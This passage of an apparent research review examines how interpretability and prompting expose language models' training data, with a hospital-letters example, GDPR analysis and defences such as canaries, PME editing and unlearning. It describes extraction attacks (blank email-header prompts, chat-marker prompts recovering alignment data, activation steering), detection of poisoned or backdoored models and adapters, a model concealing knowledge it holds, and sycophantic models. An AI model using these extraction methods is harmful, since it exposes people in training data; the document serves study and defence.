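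With the same model and emails but a simpler prompting method, however, steering reduced the number of email addresses from 7,944 to 4,472. A direction that makes a model write more addresses can also make it invent more of them or repeat the same ones. The finding shows that access to activations can increase how much personal data a model outputs. Unlike a membership test, it does not let the analyst check whether a chosen patient's record was in the training data.

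The same directions can serve as a defence. When the team removed them from the activations while the model ran, leakage fell by up to 3,562 records and the quality of the text stayed about the same. Someone who has downloaded the weights can skip that step, so this protects a hosted chatbot better than a published model.

### Explanations shown to users

The attacks on weights and activations require white-box access, but some services give every user a little information about the internals by explaining the model's decisions. For example, the hospital might offer a model that sorts letters by urgency and shows why it reached each decision. Shokri, Strobel and Zick studied in 2019 whether such explanations reveal training data, and the answer depends heavily on the kind of explanation.

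A gradient-based explanation shows how strongly each part of the input affects the result. In the simplest classifier, p = σ(w · x), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, the explanation is

∂p/∂x = p(1 − p) w

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.21 when the model is 70% confident and 0.0099 when it is 99% confident, so the same words would get importance scores about 21 times smaller at 99%. Models tend to be more confident about records they trained on, so unusually small scores are some evidence that a record was in the training data. Shokri, Strobel and Zick found that an attacker who sees only explanations of this type can identify training records about as well as one who sees the model's predictions. A hospital that hides confidence values to protect patients but displays raw gradients still reveals much of the same information.

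Other explanations return the training records that most influenced a decision. One way to find them is to estimate how the loss on the user's letter x would change if training had given slightly more weight to record xᵢ:

influence of xᵢ on x = −∇ℓ(x) · H⁻¹∇ℓ(xᵢ)

This kind of explanation discloses data directly, without a statistical test. A user who asks why a letter is urgent receives another patient's letter. Shokri, Strobel and Zick showed that an attacker can collect a significant part of a training set by asking repeatedly. If the hospital's system returned three letters each time and never repeated one, 16,667 requests would be enough to obtain all 50,000. Real systems repeat influential records and may never return others, so an attacker would need more requests and might not obtain every letter.

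Returning training records as explanations harms privacy far more than returning influence scores. Suri and colleagues tested whether a record's influence on itself reveals that it was in the training set. On their three datasets, this test scored 53.1%, 50.0% and 50.7%, the same as the plain loss test. But a record often strongly influences its own prediction, so a system that returns influential records may return the one that was submitted. An insurer who submits a patient's letter and gets the identical letter back as the explanation knows that it was in the training set.

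AttenMIA suggests that attention displays deserve similar caution. An interface that returned the full attention weights for any text would give users the measurements the attack relies on, even if they had no access to the model itself. A picture that highlights a few words reveals much less, and the attack has not been shown to work with so little information.

Shokri, Strobel and Zick also found that minorities and unusual cases were more exposed than others. In *Spurious Privacy Leakage in Neural Networks*, Zhang, Pang and Mauw (2025) measured such differences for LiRA, which uses only a model's predictions. One of their datasets contains photos of birds in which water birds mostly appear in front of water. Photos in the most exposed of the groups that break this pattern were about ten times as vulnerable as photos in groups that follow it. The gap was similar in a set of celebrity portraits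 and about fourfold in two text collections. Training methods designed to make the models more accurate on the exceptions did not consistently make those exceptions less exposed. In the hospital's letters, a man with breast cancer would be such an exception, and a low average score over all 50,000 letters would be a poor measure of the risk to him.

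## How much interpretability adds in practice

Anyone who downloads a hospital's model can query it as often as they like and can also analyse its weights. Querying takes little effort, and hiding the model's internals does not prevent it. Interpretability therefore increases the risk to patients in the training data only if it reveals information that queries would miss, or reveals the same information with less effort.

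### A fair comparison

Suppose an analyst has a budget c that covers computing time, labour and the collection of any data a method needs. Let F₀(c) be the number of true facts about the training data that the analyst finds by spending the whole budget on prompting, and F₁(c) the number found by spending it on interpretability. The gain is

G(c) = F₁(c) − F₀(c)

A comparison of what an analyst learns with and without interpretability should exclude facts that the analyst could have guessed without the model. Excluding them matters most when the interpretability tool is itself an AI model. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* traced many apparent successes of the activation oracles released for Qwen3 models to paraphrasing nearby text, the weakness that Bauer and colleagues describe.

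Using interpretability methods can yield less information than doing without them. In the PersonaQA test, questioning the models directly worked far better than using the oracle. Marchyok and colleagues extracted more personal names with steering, but fewer email addresses when they combined it with a simpler prompting method.

Having the weights also gives the analyst exact token probabilities, full control over the input and the ability to train a copy, none of which involves interpretability. Diff Mining uses the output scores of the two models it compares, and ADRA trains a copy of the model.

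### What prompting alone reveals

In *On the Privacy of LLMs*, Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) measured what an attacker can extract with almost no knowledge. Their attacker sees only the text a model returns, and knows what an email address looks like but no real addresses. In each run, they prompted GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, 5,000 times with an email header whose fields were all blank, and let it write up to 256 tokens each time. GPT-J was trained on the Pile, which includes emails from the energy company Enron, so the team could check its output against 86,689 real addresses from those emails. On average over three runs, the replies contained 374 different real addresses.

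Knowing more about the training data helped surprisingly little. Prompts made from the first twelve words of real training emails found 413 addresses. They made a bigger difference for phone numbers, finding 180 compared with 76 for the blank header. Prompts that openly asked for contact details, such as a sentence ending in "please send an email to", found only 114 addresses. The team suggests that the blank header works because it looks like the start of the training emails.

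The attack also takes little compute. The study's 63 runs on seven models took 45.5 hours of GPU time in total, or about 43 minutes per run.

An attacker would still have trouble using the results. Only 7.5% of the 4,963 different email-like strings that GPT-J generated were real addresses, and an attacker has no list to check them against. A membership test could help. If it recognised a fifth of the real addresses and wrongly accepted 1% of the invented ones, it would leave a mostly genuine list of about 75 real addresses and 46 invented ones. Such a test might use the weights, but comparing losses with a reference model might work just as well.

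Repetition in the training data largely determined whose details the runs recovered. All 63 runs together recovered three of the 1,806 addresses that occurred once, and 1,191 (27%) of the 4,422 that occurred at least 50 times. An address recurs when it is in a signature that every reply copies. In the hospital's letters, the doctor's name and phone number would recur at the bottom of each page, but the address of a patient with one letter would not. The recovery rates don't apply directly to the hospital example, because fine-tuning usually passes over a small dataset several times.

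Prompting can also extract the data that developers guard most closely. After pretraining, a developer trains a chat model on selected conversations, worked mathematics problems and examples of safe behaviour, with special markers showing where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, start a prompt with those markers and let the model continue. The model has learned that a user's message follows such a marker, so it writes one, and the result often resembles an example from its training.

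Earlier studies mostly counted word-for-word matches. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, ICML 2026) instead uses an embedding model, which turns texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. According to the paper's lay summary, the leak is at least ten times what people had believed. That ratio depends on what counts as a match. A mathematics problem with the same structure as a training example but different numbers might be an altered copy, or the model might have learned to write such problems in general.

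Their second test avoids this difficulty by training a base model on the extracted data. The trained model recovered a meaningful part of the original model's performance, and a competitor would care more about that performance than about the wording. SELECT serves the same purpose but requires the weights of two models.

The study covers only open models. A hosted chatbot normally adds the markers itself, so a customer can't send one alone. The attack therefore requires control over the exact input. Anyone with the weights has that control and can run the attack without analyzing the weights or activations.

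### Frontier models that read weights

Most of the white-box attacks on training data required specialists to write code for each method and, in some cases, train hundreds of shadow models. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (November 2026), Takehi, Teoh and colleagues reported a possible shortcut. They gave the weights of small networks to GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, and asked what the networks had learned to do. If this worked on large models, anyone could examine a training set by asking questions in plain English.

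The experiment most relevant to training data used three language models of about 7 million weights each, one trained on Python code, one on English, and one on Japanese written in Latin letters. The team removed the parts that connect each model's internal numbers to characters, leaving only the middle layers. Astra named the right language in all six attempts, two for each model. Because there were only three models, the result is weaker than six successes might suggest. Someone guessing at random among the three languages would get all three models right once in 27 tries on average.

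In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) repeated the experiments with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and wrote down the grading rules before each experiment. Kundu trained new networks for most of the tests, so the table is not a ranking of the two AI models.

| Question | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Which game does the network play? | 4 of 4 games | 14 of 20 attempts |
| Which shape does the image generator draw? | 3 of 3 shapes | 9 of 15 attempts |
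| Which language did the model train on? | 6 of 6 attempts | 5 of 15 attempts |
| Which attention heads copy earlier text? | Exact list for all 3 models | Main head named in 15 of 15 attempts |
| Which of two models is sycophantic, from weights alone? | 0 of 4 attempts | 6 of 6 attempts |

Claude's five correct answers about language don't show that it could identify the language, because it answered "English" in all 15 runs, with a confidence of only 30% to 40%. It had found that the Python model used about 75 to 100 separate directions for characters, while the other two models used 26 to 38. This difference could have pointed to Python, because source code uses many more symbols than ordinary prose. Claude instead attributed every estimate to English, and it never considered romanised Japanese.

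Yet in the same runs Claude analysed the models' internal mechanisms well. It always found the main copying head, a part of the attention mechanism that looks for an earlier occurrence of the current text and repeats what came next. It found the head by multiplying weight matrices, a standard interpretability technique that the prompt did not mention. Kundu concludes that Claude can read structure it recognises, but falls back on prior expectations when asked about training data.

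Other tests fit this description. Kundu disguised the size of four control networks, and in 47 of 56 runs Claude named whichever standard task had the same numbers of inputs and outputs. When image generators drew circles, squares or triangles, it said they drew handwritten digits in 11 of 21 runs. With Atari games, it correctly identified which of the console's 128 bytes of memory mattered most to a network. It then named the game by recalling published lists of what each byte stores, but nobody has published such a list for the hospital's letters.

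In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) asked the same Claude model directly which images a classifier had trained on. The classifiers had about 125,000 weights, and Claude had to work without code. It recognised CIFAR-10, a famous collection of small photos of animals and vehicles, with at least 90% confidence. But it also named CIFAR-10 for all three classifiers trained on photos of fast food. It said with 70% confidence that a satellite image classifier was for animal photos, and interpreted the output for trees as "frog".

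A further test showed that Claude's correct answers came from knowing CIFAR-10's usual class order. Ahmed moved the vehicle classes to different output positions, which left the classifier as accurate as before. Claude still found that those outputs belonged together, but it named them according to the usual order, so it was wrong about all nine pairs of classes it interpreted. Most of these tests were run only once, but they suggest that when a classifier is trained on a private dataset, an AI model may notice real patterns in the weights and then attribute them to a similar public dataset.

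Claude estimated from the weights of a cat and dog classifier that the correlation between red and green in the training images was 0.93 to 0.95. The true value was 0.932, though Claude then named the wrong dataset. A general-purpose model can evidently recover simple statistics of the training data from the weights.

### Why the input layer reveals so much

Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, found that reading a game network mostly means reading its first layer. The reason follows from the training rule. Let wᵢⱼ be the weight from input xⱼ to neuron i, and δᵢ the rate at which the loss changes with that neuron's total input. Then

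∂ℓ/∂wᵢⱼ = δᵢ xⱼ

If an input xⱼ was zero in every training example, the gradient for its first-layer weights was always zero, and those weights stayed near their small starting values. In these networks, each input stands for one kind of object in one square of a board, so the sizes of the first-layer weights show where each kind of object appeared during training. When the team trained a network on a new version of Whac-A-Mole, Astra found the nine holes in the board. In a less thoroughly trained network that used only six of the holes, it found only those six.

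This is information about training data, but getting it doesn't require a frontier model. In *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, Goedecke (2026) drew the same map with three lines of Python, and a person can recognise most of the games from the picture. So Astra adds only a little convenience. It also missed most of what the map does not show, such as which action hits a mole.

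The same rule affects language models, where the inputs are tokens. It probably helps explain why unused tokens in gpt-oss have unusually short embeddings, and it could matter more for a fine-tuned model. If the hospital updates a separate table of input embeddings without weight decay, only the embeddings of tokens in its letters will change. Subtracting the base model's table would reveal every token in the letters, which could include the name of a rare drug if it has its own token. LoRA usually avoids this leak because it leaves the embeddings unchanged, and models that share one table between input and output avoid it too.

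Goworek and colleagues saw a version of this in a security test. They trained two small language models, one of them on data that included examples teaching it to write gibberish after a certain keyword. Astra, reading the weights as text, identified the poisoned model in 10 of 10 runs. It relied on a few rare tokens whose embeddings looked trained in one model and untouched in the other. Those tokens probably came from the gibberish, but Astra mistook them for the keyword.

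Astra found much less on harder versions of the task. When the poisoned examples came only in a later round of training, it was right in 7 of 10 runs, which is not clearly better than guessing. When given two adapters, one of which made a model lie or run a scam, it picked the malicious one in 23 of 32 trials. Guessing would do that well about 1% of the time, but the trials used only four adapters. Astra could not tell which of two adapters contained a backdoor, and it never found a keyword or described what a malicious adapter did.

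Kundu's most impressive result also looks weaker when compared with the prompting baseline. Claude had to say which of two fine-tuned models was sycophantic, meaning it agreed with whatever answer the user suggested. It was right in all 6 runs, but these covered only three pairs of models, and guessing would get all three right one time in eight. Each answer also provides at most one bit about the fine-tuning data. An analyst could have identified the sycophantic model by asking a few questions. The sycophantic models always agreed with the user, while the honest ones agreed with a wrong suggestion 16% to 23% of the time, so an honest model would accept five wrong suggestions in a row less than once in a thousand tries.

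Price is no longer much of an obstacle. Kundu's language runs cost about $1.40 each, and the sycophancy runs cost 43 cents each. Printing weights as text becomes expensive for large models. At the rates Kundu reports, having Claude read the weights once would cost about $420 for a 40-million-weight adapter and about $84,000 for an 8-billion-weight model. But an AI model that can write code doesn't need to read every number. In the language and sycophancy tests, Claude ran its own calculations on the weights.

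The evidence is still limited. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, points out that some of the original findings rest on three or four correct answers to toy problems. The evidence is similarly limited in chemistry and engineering. Alvi and Arróyave (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming for Materials Science*, had a language model write small networks that ranked alloys usefully, but they report less success when the model had to read or edit networks trained elsewhere.

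### Who loses and who gains

The number of facts leaked does not show who is harmed by the leak. In *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?*, Domingo-Ferrer (2025) argues that the danger to people in the data is smaller than research papers tend to suggest. For example, property inference might show that a model was trained mostly on pictures of white men. This may embarrass the developer, but it reveals nothing about any particular man in the pictures.

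How far this argument reaches depends on what else the attacker knows. Suppose a share r of the hospital's patients have HIV, and an insurer knows that Neil is one of the patients. Without other information about him, the insurer would estimate

P(Neil has HIV | Neil is in the data) = r

If r is close to the rate in the whole town, the insurer has learned almost nothing. If r is 20%, it has learned enough to treat Neil worse, though he probably doesn't have HIV. If r is 100%, it knows his diagnosis.

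Domingo-Ferrer makes an exception for datasets about one person or a few. This is because, with one person in the data, r in the formula can only be 0 or 1, so a property of the dataset is a property of that person. The paper's example is federated learning, in which many devices each train on their own data and share only the resulting updates. If a phone trains on its owner's health measurements, anyone who infers a property of that data learns something about the owner. An adapter that a company fine-tunes on one customer's messages would carry the same risk, as would a separate adapter for a clinic with three patients, though the hospital might not think of the clinic's data as a dataset about individuals.

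Domingo-Ferrer is also sceptical of membership inference. An attacker who knows Neil's age, sex and postcode and finds a matching record in the training data can't be sure it is Neil's, unless the data covers everyone in the area. If several records match and their diagnoses differ, the attacker doesn't learn his diagnosis either. This argument works well for a table with a few columns but badly for letters. Two letters of 3,000 characters are almost never the same, so someone who confirms that a particular letter was in the training data knows whose it was. The argument also assumes the attacker needs to be certain, but an insurer can act on a probability. Domingo-Ferrer accepts that membership tests work far better on fine-tuned language models than on pretrained ones, and the hospital's model is fine-tuned.

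So far, interpretability has posed a greater risk to developers than to the people in their training data. Most of the tools detect what many training examples have in common, such as a topic, a mixture of domains or a recurring phrase, and a company's trade secret is often a pattern of this kind. The tools are weakest at recovering information that appears in only one or two letters, as a patient's secret usually does, and prompting also finds little of it. Steering is the main exception, because it brought out personal details that prompts alone had missed.

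Other people gain when training data becomes easier to examine. Domingo-Ferrer sees property inference as more useful for auditing than for attacking, because it can show that a dataset leaves out women or some other group. Patients may want to find out whether the hospital used their letters without permission. The gpt-oss analysis gave the public some evidence about data that OpenAI had not described. Security teams benefit if they can find a poisoned model before installing it. But if an audit reveals the hospital's mix of patients to a regulator and the regulator publishes it, an insurer can learn it too.

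Wrong inferences about training data can also cause harm. If an AI model can misidentify satellite images as photos of animals with 70% confidence, it could also wrongly identify a medical database as part of a company's training data. Acting on such a finding therefore requires a second kind of evidence, such as text that the company's model reproduces.

### The test in European law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, protects information about identifiable people. Whether someone is identifiable depends on all the means reasonably likely to be used to identify them, given the cost, the time needed, the technology available and how it is developing. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which consists mainly of the EU's national privacy authorities, applied this test to AI models in its Opinion 28/2024.

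The board rejected the idea that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous, and told authorities to decide case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood is insignificant that somebody could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, or obtain such data through queries, intentionally or not. Authorities must consider the means that the developer or anyone else might reasonably use. The opinion also lists attacks that a developer may need to test against, including membership inference, model inversion and reconstruction. If the hospital tests only its chatbot's answers, it hasn't checked whether somebody could extract personal data directly from the model.

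By this standard, prompting alone can show that a model is not anonymous. GPT-J would be hard to call anonymous, because prompting it with a blank email header produces hundreds of real people's addresses in under an hour of computing. Interpretability matters most for models that pass such prompting tests. Suppose a specialist would need six months to extract one patient's diagnosis from the weights of the hospital's model. An authority might accept that this model is anonymous, because the EU's Court of Justice held in 2016, in a case about internet addresses, that a means is not reasonably likely to be used if it takes a disproportionate effort in time, cost and labour. The authority could reach a different conclusion about the same weights if an AI agent could later do this work in an afternoon for a few dollars.

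Weight reading by frontier models has not had this effect yet, because it has revealed games, shapes and a few statistics, none of which identifies anyone. But the ability is new. Goworek and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, gave the same answer for 19 of 20 game networks, while Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, was right about 28 of 29 networks. AI agents that can write and run code are a more immediate concern. Many of the attacks are already published, and an agent can do much of the labour that makes them disproportionate today. The hospital can correct or withdraw a model that it hosts, but it can't recall weights that others have downloaded, so before publishing it should consider what tools people are likely to have in a few years.

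If the published model contains personal data, the hospital needs a legal ground for publishing it, and others who use it may also take on legal duties. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to its later use, even if the hospital trained it unlawfully.

Domingo-Ferrer objects that European rules treat releasing a trained model as about as risky as releasing its training data, and push developers towards protections that can seriously reduce accuracy. This overstates how strict the opinion is, since models can qualify as anonymous under it and each case is judged on evidence. The objection is stronger as a criticism of the burden of proof, because developers must show that extraction is very unlikely, and a failed attack shows only that one method did not work.

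The opinion guides national authorities but does not bind courts, and the rule behind it has been challenged. In September 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that data in which codes replace names is not necessarily personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable way to identify anyone. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding a similar principle to the GDPR, under which information would be personal only for those who could reasonably identify the people in it. The board and the EU's data protection supervisor urged lawmakers in February 2026 to reject that change. Under such a rule, the hospital's weights could be personal data for a laboratory with the skill to analyse them but not for a small clinic that only runs the chatbot. Cheap analysis would narrow that difference, because the clinic could use the same AI agent as the laboratory.

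## Using interpretability to find and remove memorised data before release

A hospital that wants to know whether its model leaks has an advantage over any attacker because it has the letters the model was trained on. It can check every address the model outputs against the real ones, and it can add test records to the data before training. It also has the weights, so it can try any interpretability method on the model before release.

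Soon after researchers showed that attackers could extract training text from language models, Guo, Rajani and colleagues (2020) suggested that a tool like their *FASTIF* could help check whether a model was vulnerable. *FASTIF* speeds up influence functions, which estimate how much each training record affected a prediction. For a model with 14.7 million trainable weights and about 390,000 training examples, it cut the search for the most influential examples from more than two hours to about a minute and a half. Guo and colleagues asked people to use it to detect memorisation, not to exploit it, but they did not run such a check themselves. Much of the speed came from examining only the training examples most similar to the test case. A shortlist of 5,000 contained only about a fifth of the most influential examples, so a developer who relied on it to find leaks would miss many.

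A fuller test has five steps:

1. The developer plants made-up records in the training data, or chooses real ones, and holds back similar records for comparison.
2. After training, the developer prompts the model and counts how many of these records it outputs.
3. The developer inspects the activations and weights for records that the prompts did not bring out.
4. The developer changes the model or the training data to remove what turned up.
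5. The developer repeats steps 2 and 3, using some prompts and tools that played no part in step 4.

### Planting records

Researchers call a planted record a canary. The hospital could add letters about patients who do not exist, each with a random four-digit code, and later test whether the model has learned which code belongs to which patient. Checking only whether the model outputs the code would miss partial memorisation. The tester therefore ranks all 10,000 possible codes by the probability the model gives them. If the right code has rank r, then

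exposure = log₂ 10,000 − log₂ r

The maximum exposure is 13.3, when the right code ranks first. A code the model never saw is equally likely to rank in the top or bottom half, so the median exposure of such codes is about 1.

The result depends heavily on how the tester designs the canaries. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b to sort bank customers' messages by subject (*Unmasking the Secret Code*, 2026). They added 64 made-up customers, whose codes always appeared in the answers the model was trained to give. In one version of the training data, the customer's message also contained the code, while in the other it was blacked out. They then tested the model with the code hidden. After training with blacked-out codes, median exposure reached the maximum by 16 appearances. After training with visible codes, it was still below 1.2 after 64 appearances, about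 chance level, because the model had learned to copy the code from the message, which did not require storing it.

A hospital could easily misjudge the risk by putting canaries in the wrong place. Suppose its model learns to write letters from doctors' notes, with the loss computed only on the letter, and the notes always contain the patient's hospital number. A canary number that appears only in the letter would overstate the risk to real hospital numbers. If it also appears in the notes, it would understate the risk to anything the doctors add to the letter from memory, such as a colleague's mobile number.

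Timing also matters. In the same banking task, the team showed the model each canary eight times, in the first, middle or last fifth of training. The table gives the median exposure for each period.

| Step size during training | First fifth | Middle fifth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 3.7 | 8.7 | 13.3 |
| Falling towards the end | 8.8 | 8.2 | 1.3 |

If the training steps stay the same size, the model best memorises the records it trained on last. If the steps shrink towards the end, as they do in many training runs, the last records hardly change the weights. A hospital that planted all its canaries in the final batch of letters could therefore conclude that its model memorises nothing or everything, depending on the step size, which is unrelated to the patients.

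A canary's exposure also depends on how often the other canaries appear. Canaries that appeared four times had a median exposure of 3.4 when every canary appeared four times, and 13.3 when others in the set appeared more often. Training on frequent codes may make the model better at recalling codes in general, including rare ones. If so, canaries could also make real patients' numbers easier to extract. It would be safer to plant canaries in a test copy and release a model trained without them.

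*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) planted canaries, each 1, 4 or 16 times, while pretraining a language model with about a billion weights. Leakage depended on how often a canary was repeated and how the experimenters chose its secret. A single canary score is therefore weak evidence of how much other kinds of record leak. Schwarzschild and colleagues recommend testing with the secret visible, hidden and replaced by a different one, and varying the timing and mix of canaries.

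A test can also use real medical text. In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) took published clinical cases and gave each one a made-up patient identifier, such as ZYRA-4927. They fine-tuned models to read a case and name the diagnosis of the patient with that identifier. They then tested the models by asking for the diagnosis with only the identifier. A model that had learned medicine without memorising the patients' diagnoses could only guess from how common each diagnosis is.

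To correct for such guesses, they split the data at random into two halves and trained one model on each. Each model then serves as the reference for the other, as a base model does in membership tests. Anything both models could learn from their own half, such as which diagnoses are common, cancels out. This is a version of Feldman's memorisation score that needs two models instead of hundreds. However, the hospital would be testing models trained on 25,000 letters each, not the model it plans to release. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that smaller training sets lead to more memorisation, so the result would probably overstate the risk a little.

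Some developers already publish tests of this kind. According to Schwarzschild and colleagues, Google reported how often PaLM 2 recovered planted canaries, and how often Gemini 1.5 and Gemma 2 reproduced sampled training passages exactly or approximately. All of these tests look at the model's output. Most passages in a random sample of training data occur only once, and models seldom memorise those, so a low average rate can hide a high rate among passages that recur.

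### Looking for what prompts miss

A model may hold information that it does not give when asked. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), one model did not acknowledge having information about the user's gender, but its activations during the refusal strongly indicated the right answer. The paper also used fuzzing, which adds random noise to the activations while the model generates text. Earlier studies had found that this noise can make a model more likely to reveal a secret.

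The hospital could rerun its prompts with added noise, or with the kind of steering used in UniLeak, and count the additional real details that appear.

*ISACL* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) introduces a detector designed to predict a leak before the model writes anything. Once the model has processed the whole prompt, but before it produces its first new token, the detector takes the final layer's activations, averages them over the prompt, and passes the average to a small classifier.

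To train the classifier, the team gave models excerpts from well-known novels and had them continue the text. They scored each continuation by how much of its wording matched the novel's, in the same order. They labelled the top-scoring 30% as leaks and the bottom 30% as safe, and discarded the rest. On this test the classifier was right 74% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 92% for Llama 3.1 70B. When it was also given passages from a database of protected texts, it reached 77% and 94%. When the team kept only the top and bottom 10% of continuations, accuracy without the database rose to 92% and 100%.

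These numbers overstate how well the detector would work in practice, for two reasons. A real system can't discard the ambiguous cases, which are the hardest to classify. Far fewer than half of all prompts would also lead to leaks. Suppose one prompt in a hundred leads to copying, and the detector correctly classifies 94% of each kind of prompt. Out of 10,000 prompts, it would flag 94 of the 100 that lead to copying, along with 594 harmless ones.

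ISACL was far more accurate than asking the language model itself whether it was about to copy, which was right 50% to 65% of the time. But a developer can do better by letting the model write the continuation and comparing it with the original. The team used that comparison to decide which cases were leaks, so the classifier can at best match it. ISACL is faster, taking 0.06 seconds per prompt with the 8B model, compared with 0.43 seconds for writing and comparing. Before release, developers usually have time for the slower method, which is more reliable. ISACL makes more sense as a monitor on a running service, where it could stop an answer before the user sees any of it.

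Zhang and colleagues also tested the 70B model on books from 2025, which it could not have trained on. The model's continuations had little in common with the real text, so there were no leaks to detect. They could have used the same books to measure how often the classifier raises false alarms on text the model has never seen. A hospital would need to know this before letting the classifier block letters.

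### Two ways to intervene

Once a test has found a leak, the developer can either alter the model's computations as it generates text or edit its weights. Frikha, Ar Razi and colleagues (2025) took the first approach in *PrivacyScalpel*. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B on the Enron emails and gave it prompts containing real people's names, such as "The email address of Karen Arnold is". The model gave the right address in 5.15% of cases.

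The team trained a probe on each layer to recognise text containing email addresses, and picked layer 9, where the probe did best. On that layer's activations they trained a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features. They then tried two interventions, both applied only at the model's current position in the text. One sets the features that are most active on email addresses to zero. The other steers the features,

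z′ = z + αv

where z holds the active features, v is the direction a probe associates with email addresses, and α is a negative number that pushes the model away from them.

Setting 2,000 features to zero cut leakage to 0.01% and lowered the average score on three question-answering benchmarks from 58.5% to about 58%. The best steering result was zero leakage with a score of 58.2%. On Llama 2 7B, steering reduced leakage from 2.92% to zero and the score from 65.8% to 65.3%.

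The team credits the autoencoder for the small drop in the Gemma score, since setting 2,000 of the layer's raw activations to zero reduced the score to 55.4%. That comparison is uneven because layer 9 has only 2,304 raw activations per token, so this zeroed 87% of them, compared with 3% of the features. The steering results are a fairer comparison, and the autoencoder made little difference in them. Steering the raw activations left 0.03% leakage and a score of 58.1%.

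The benchmarks cover general knowledge, science and everyday physics, but they do not test whether the model can still write an email address when it should. A hospital model that could no longer add the clinic's own contact details to a letter would still pass all three.

Ruzzetti, Xompero and colleagues (2025), in *Private Memorization Editing*, change the weights. Their method, PME, treats the last matrix W in each layer's MLP as a lookup table that turns an input pattern, the key k, into an output, the value v = Wk. For each leaked address, the team computes the key that the training text before the address produces. They then choose a new value that makes the model write a dummy such as "mail@domain.com". The change to the matrix is

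Δ = (V\* − V₀\*) K\*ᵀ (K₀K₀ᵀ + K\*K\*ᵀ)⁻¹

Here K\* holds the keys for the leaked records, V₀\* their current values and V\* the new ones. K₀ holds keys from ordinary Wikipedia text, and including it keeps the edit from disturbing how the model handles such text. PME spreads the change over all the layers, with larger changes in layers that contributed more to the leaked answer.

The main test used GPT-J, the model that produced Enron email addresses when prompted with a blank email header. Given the 200 tokens that preceded an email address in the training data, GPT-J correctly produced 537 addresses before the edit and none afterwards. Correct phone numbers fell from 161 to 5, and web addresses from 168 to 2. The edit was less effective on web addresses in GPT-Neo 1.3B, a smaller model, where 16 of 75 remained.

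General ability hardly changed, even when the team edited all three kinds of detail in GPT-J at once. Accuracy on three multiple-choice benchmarks stayed the same to the nearest percentage point. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, a measure of the model's uncertainty rose from 3.98 to 4.07 on one version and from 5.96 to 6.48 on another.

The team also tested GRACE, an older method that stores a correction for specific prompts. The results show why the last step of a leakage test needs fresh prompts. Both methods made their corrections using the 200-token prompts, and the table shows how many real email addresses GPT-J produced afterwards.

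| Length of prompt | No edit | GRACE | PME |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens | 537 | 7 | 0 |
| 100 tokens | 476 | 386 | 1 |
| 50 tokens | 353 | 313 | 1 |

GRACE removed 99% of the leaks when retested with the original prompts, but less than a fifth with shorter versions of the same prompts. A developer who used only the original prompts would have overestimated how well it worked.

Another risk is that removing some memorised details will cause the model to output others. Ruzzetti and colleagues checked for this and found that the edited GPT-J produced 54 to 74 new strings that looked like personal details, depending on prompt length, but none was correct.

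PME can edit only what the developer has already found. The team built its list from details that the model gave in reply to prompts, so a record that appears only under steering would stay in the model. The method also suits details with a recognisable format, and Ruzzetti and colleagues accept that it can't handle secrets that depend on context. A diagnosis mentioned halfway through a letter is one example.

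### Suppression and removal

If the hospital had truly removed a letter from its model, nobody could tell that model from one that had never trained on the letter. The leakage figures for PrivacyScalpel and PME show only that the model no longer outputs certain details in reply to certain prompts, not that it meets this standard.

PrivacyScalpel and the defence based on UniLeak don't remove memorised data. They leave the model's weights unchanged, so anyone who downloads the model can run it without them. PME changes the weights, but a small change that redirects an answer may leave most of the stored information in place. Much of the evidence on whether changing the weights removes the information comes from unlearning, a family of methods that train a model further to make it forget something.

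Supposedly forgotten knowledge can sometimes be recovered without access to the model's internals. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) recovered some by adding phrases to the prompt that emphasised its key words. The paper's explanation is that unlearning mostly shifts the model's attention away from those words.

Further training is a stronger test. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) used two methods to erase 18 concepts from a small Gemma model, then fine-tuned it on paragraphs about each concept. The paragraphs did not contain the answers to the test questions, so any answers that came back must have survived in the weights or followed from information that had. Accuracy recovered fully under both methods after two passes through the paragraphs.

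Extra training on a different subject can also bring back erased information. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), text with the same format but different names revived forgotten information, while text about the same names in a different format did not. The hospital's deleted letter may therefore be most likely to resurface after training on other letters, which another clinic would use to adapt the model to its own patients. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) suggests why unrelated training can have this effect. Later fine-tuning moved the weights almost exactly along the same line as the erasure had. The paper's interpretation is that the fine-tuning undid the erasure rather than causing random drift.

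In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) looked directly for the remaining information. Their main experiment used a small transformer that had memorised one planted sentence. They applied five unlearning methods, and four stopped the model from reciting the sentence.

 

After all five, a probe could still pick out the memorised text from the activations with 100% accuracy. They also used MEMIT, a weight-editing method closely related to PME, on a version with nine planted secrets. MEMIT reduced the probability of recall from 97.8% to less than 0.01%, but the probe still scored 100%. Finally, they took a model that had memorised the secrets and trained it to imitate one that never had. The trained model stopped reciting the secrets, but the probe scored 92% on it, compared with at most 66% on the model it imitated.

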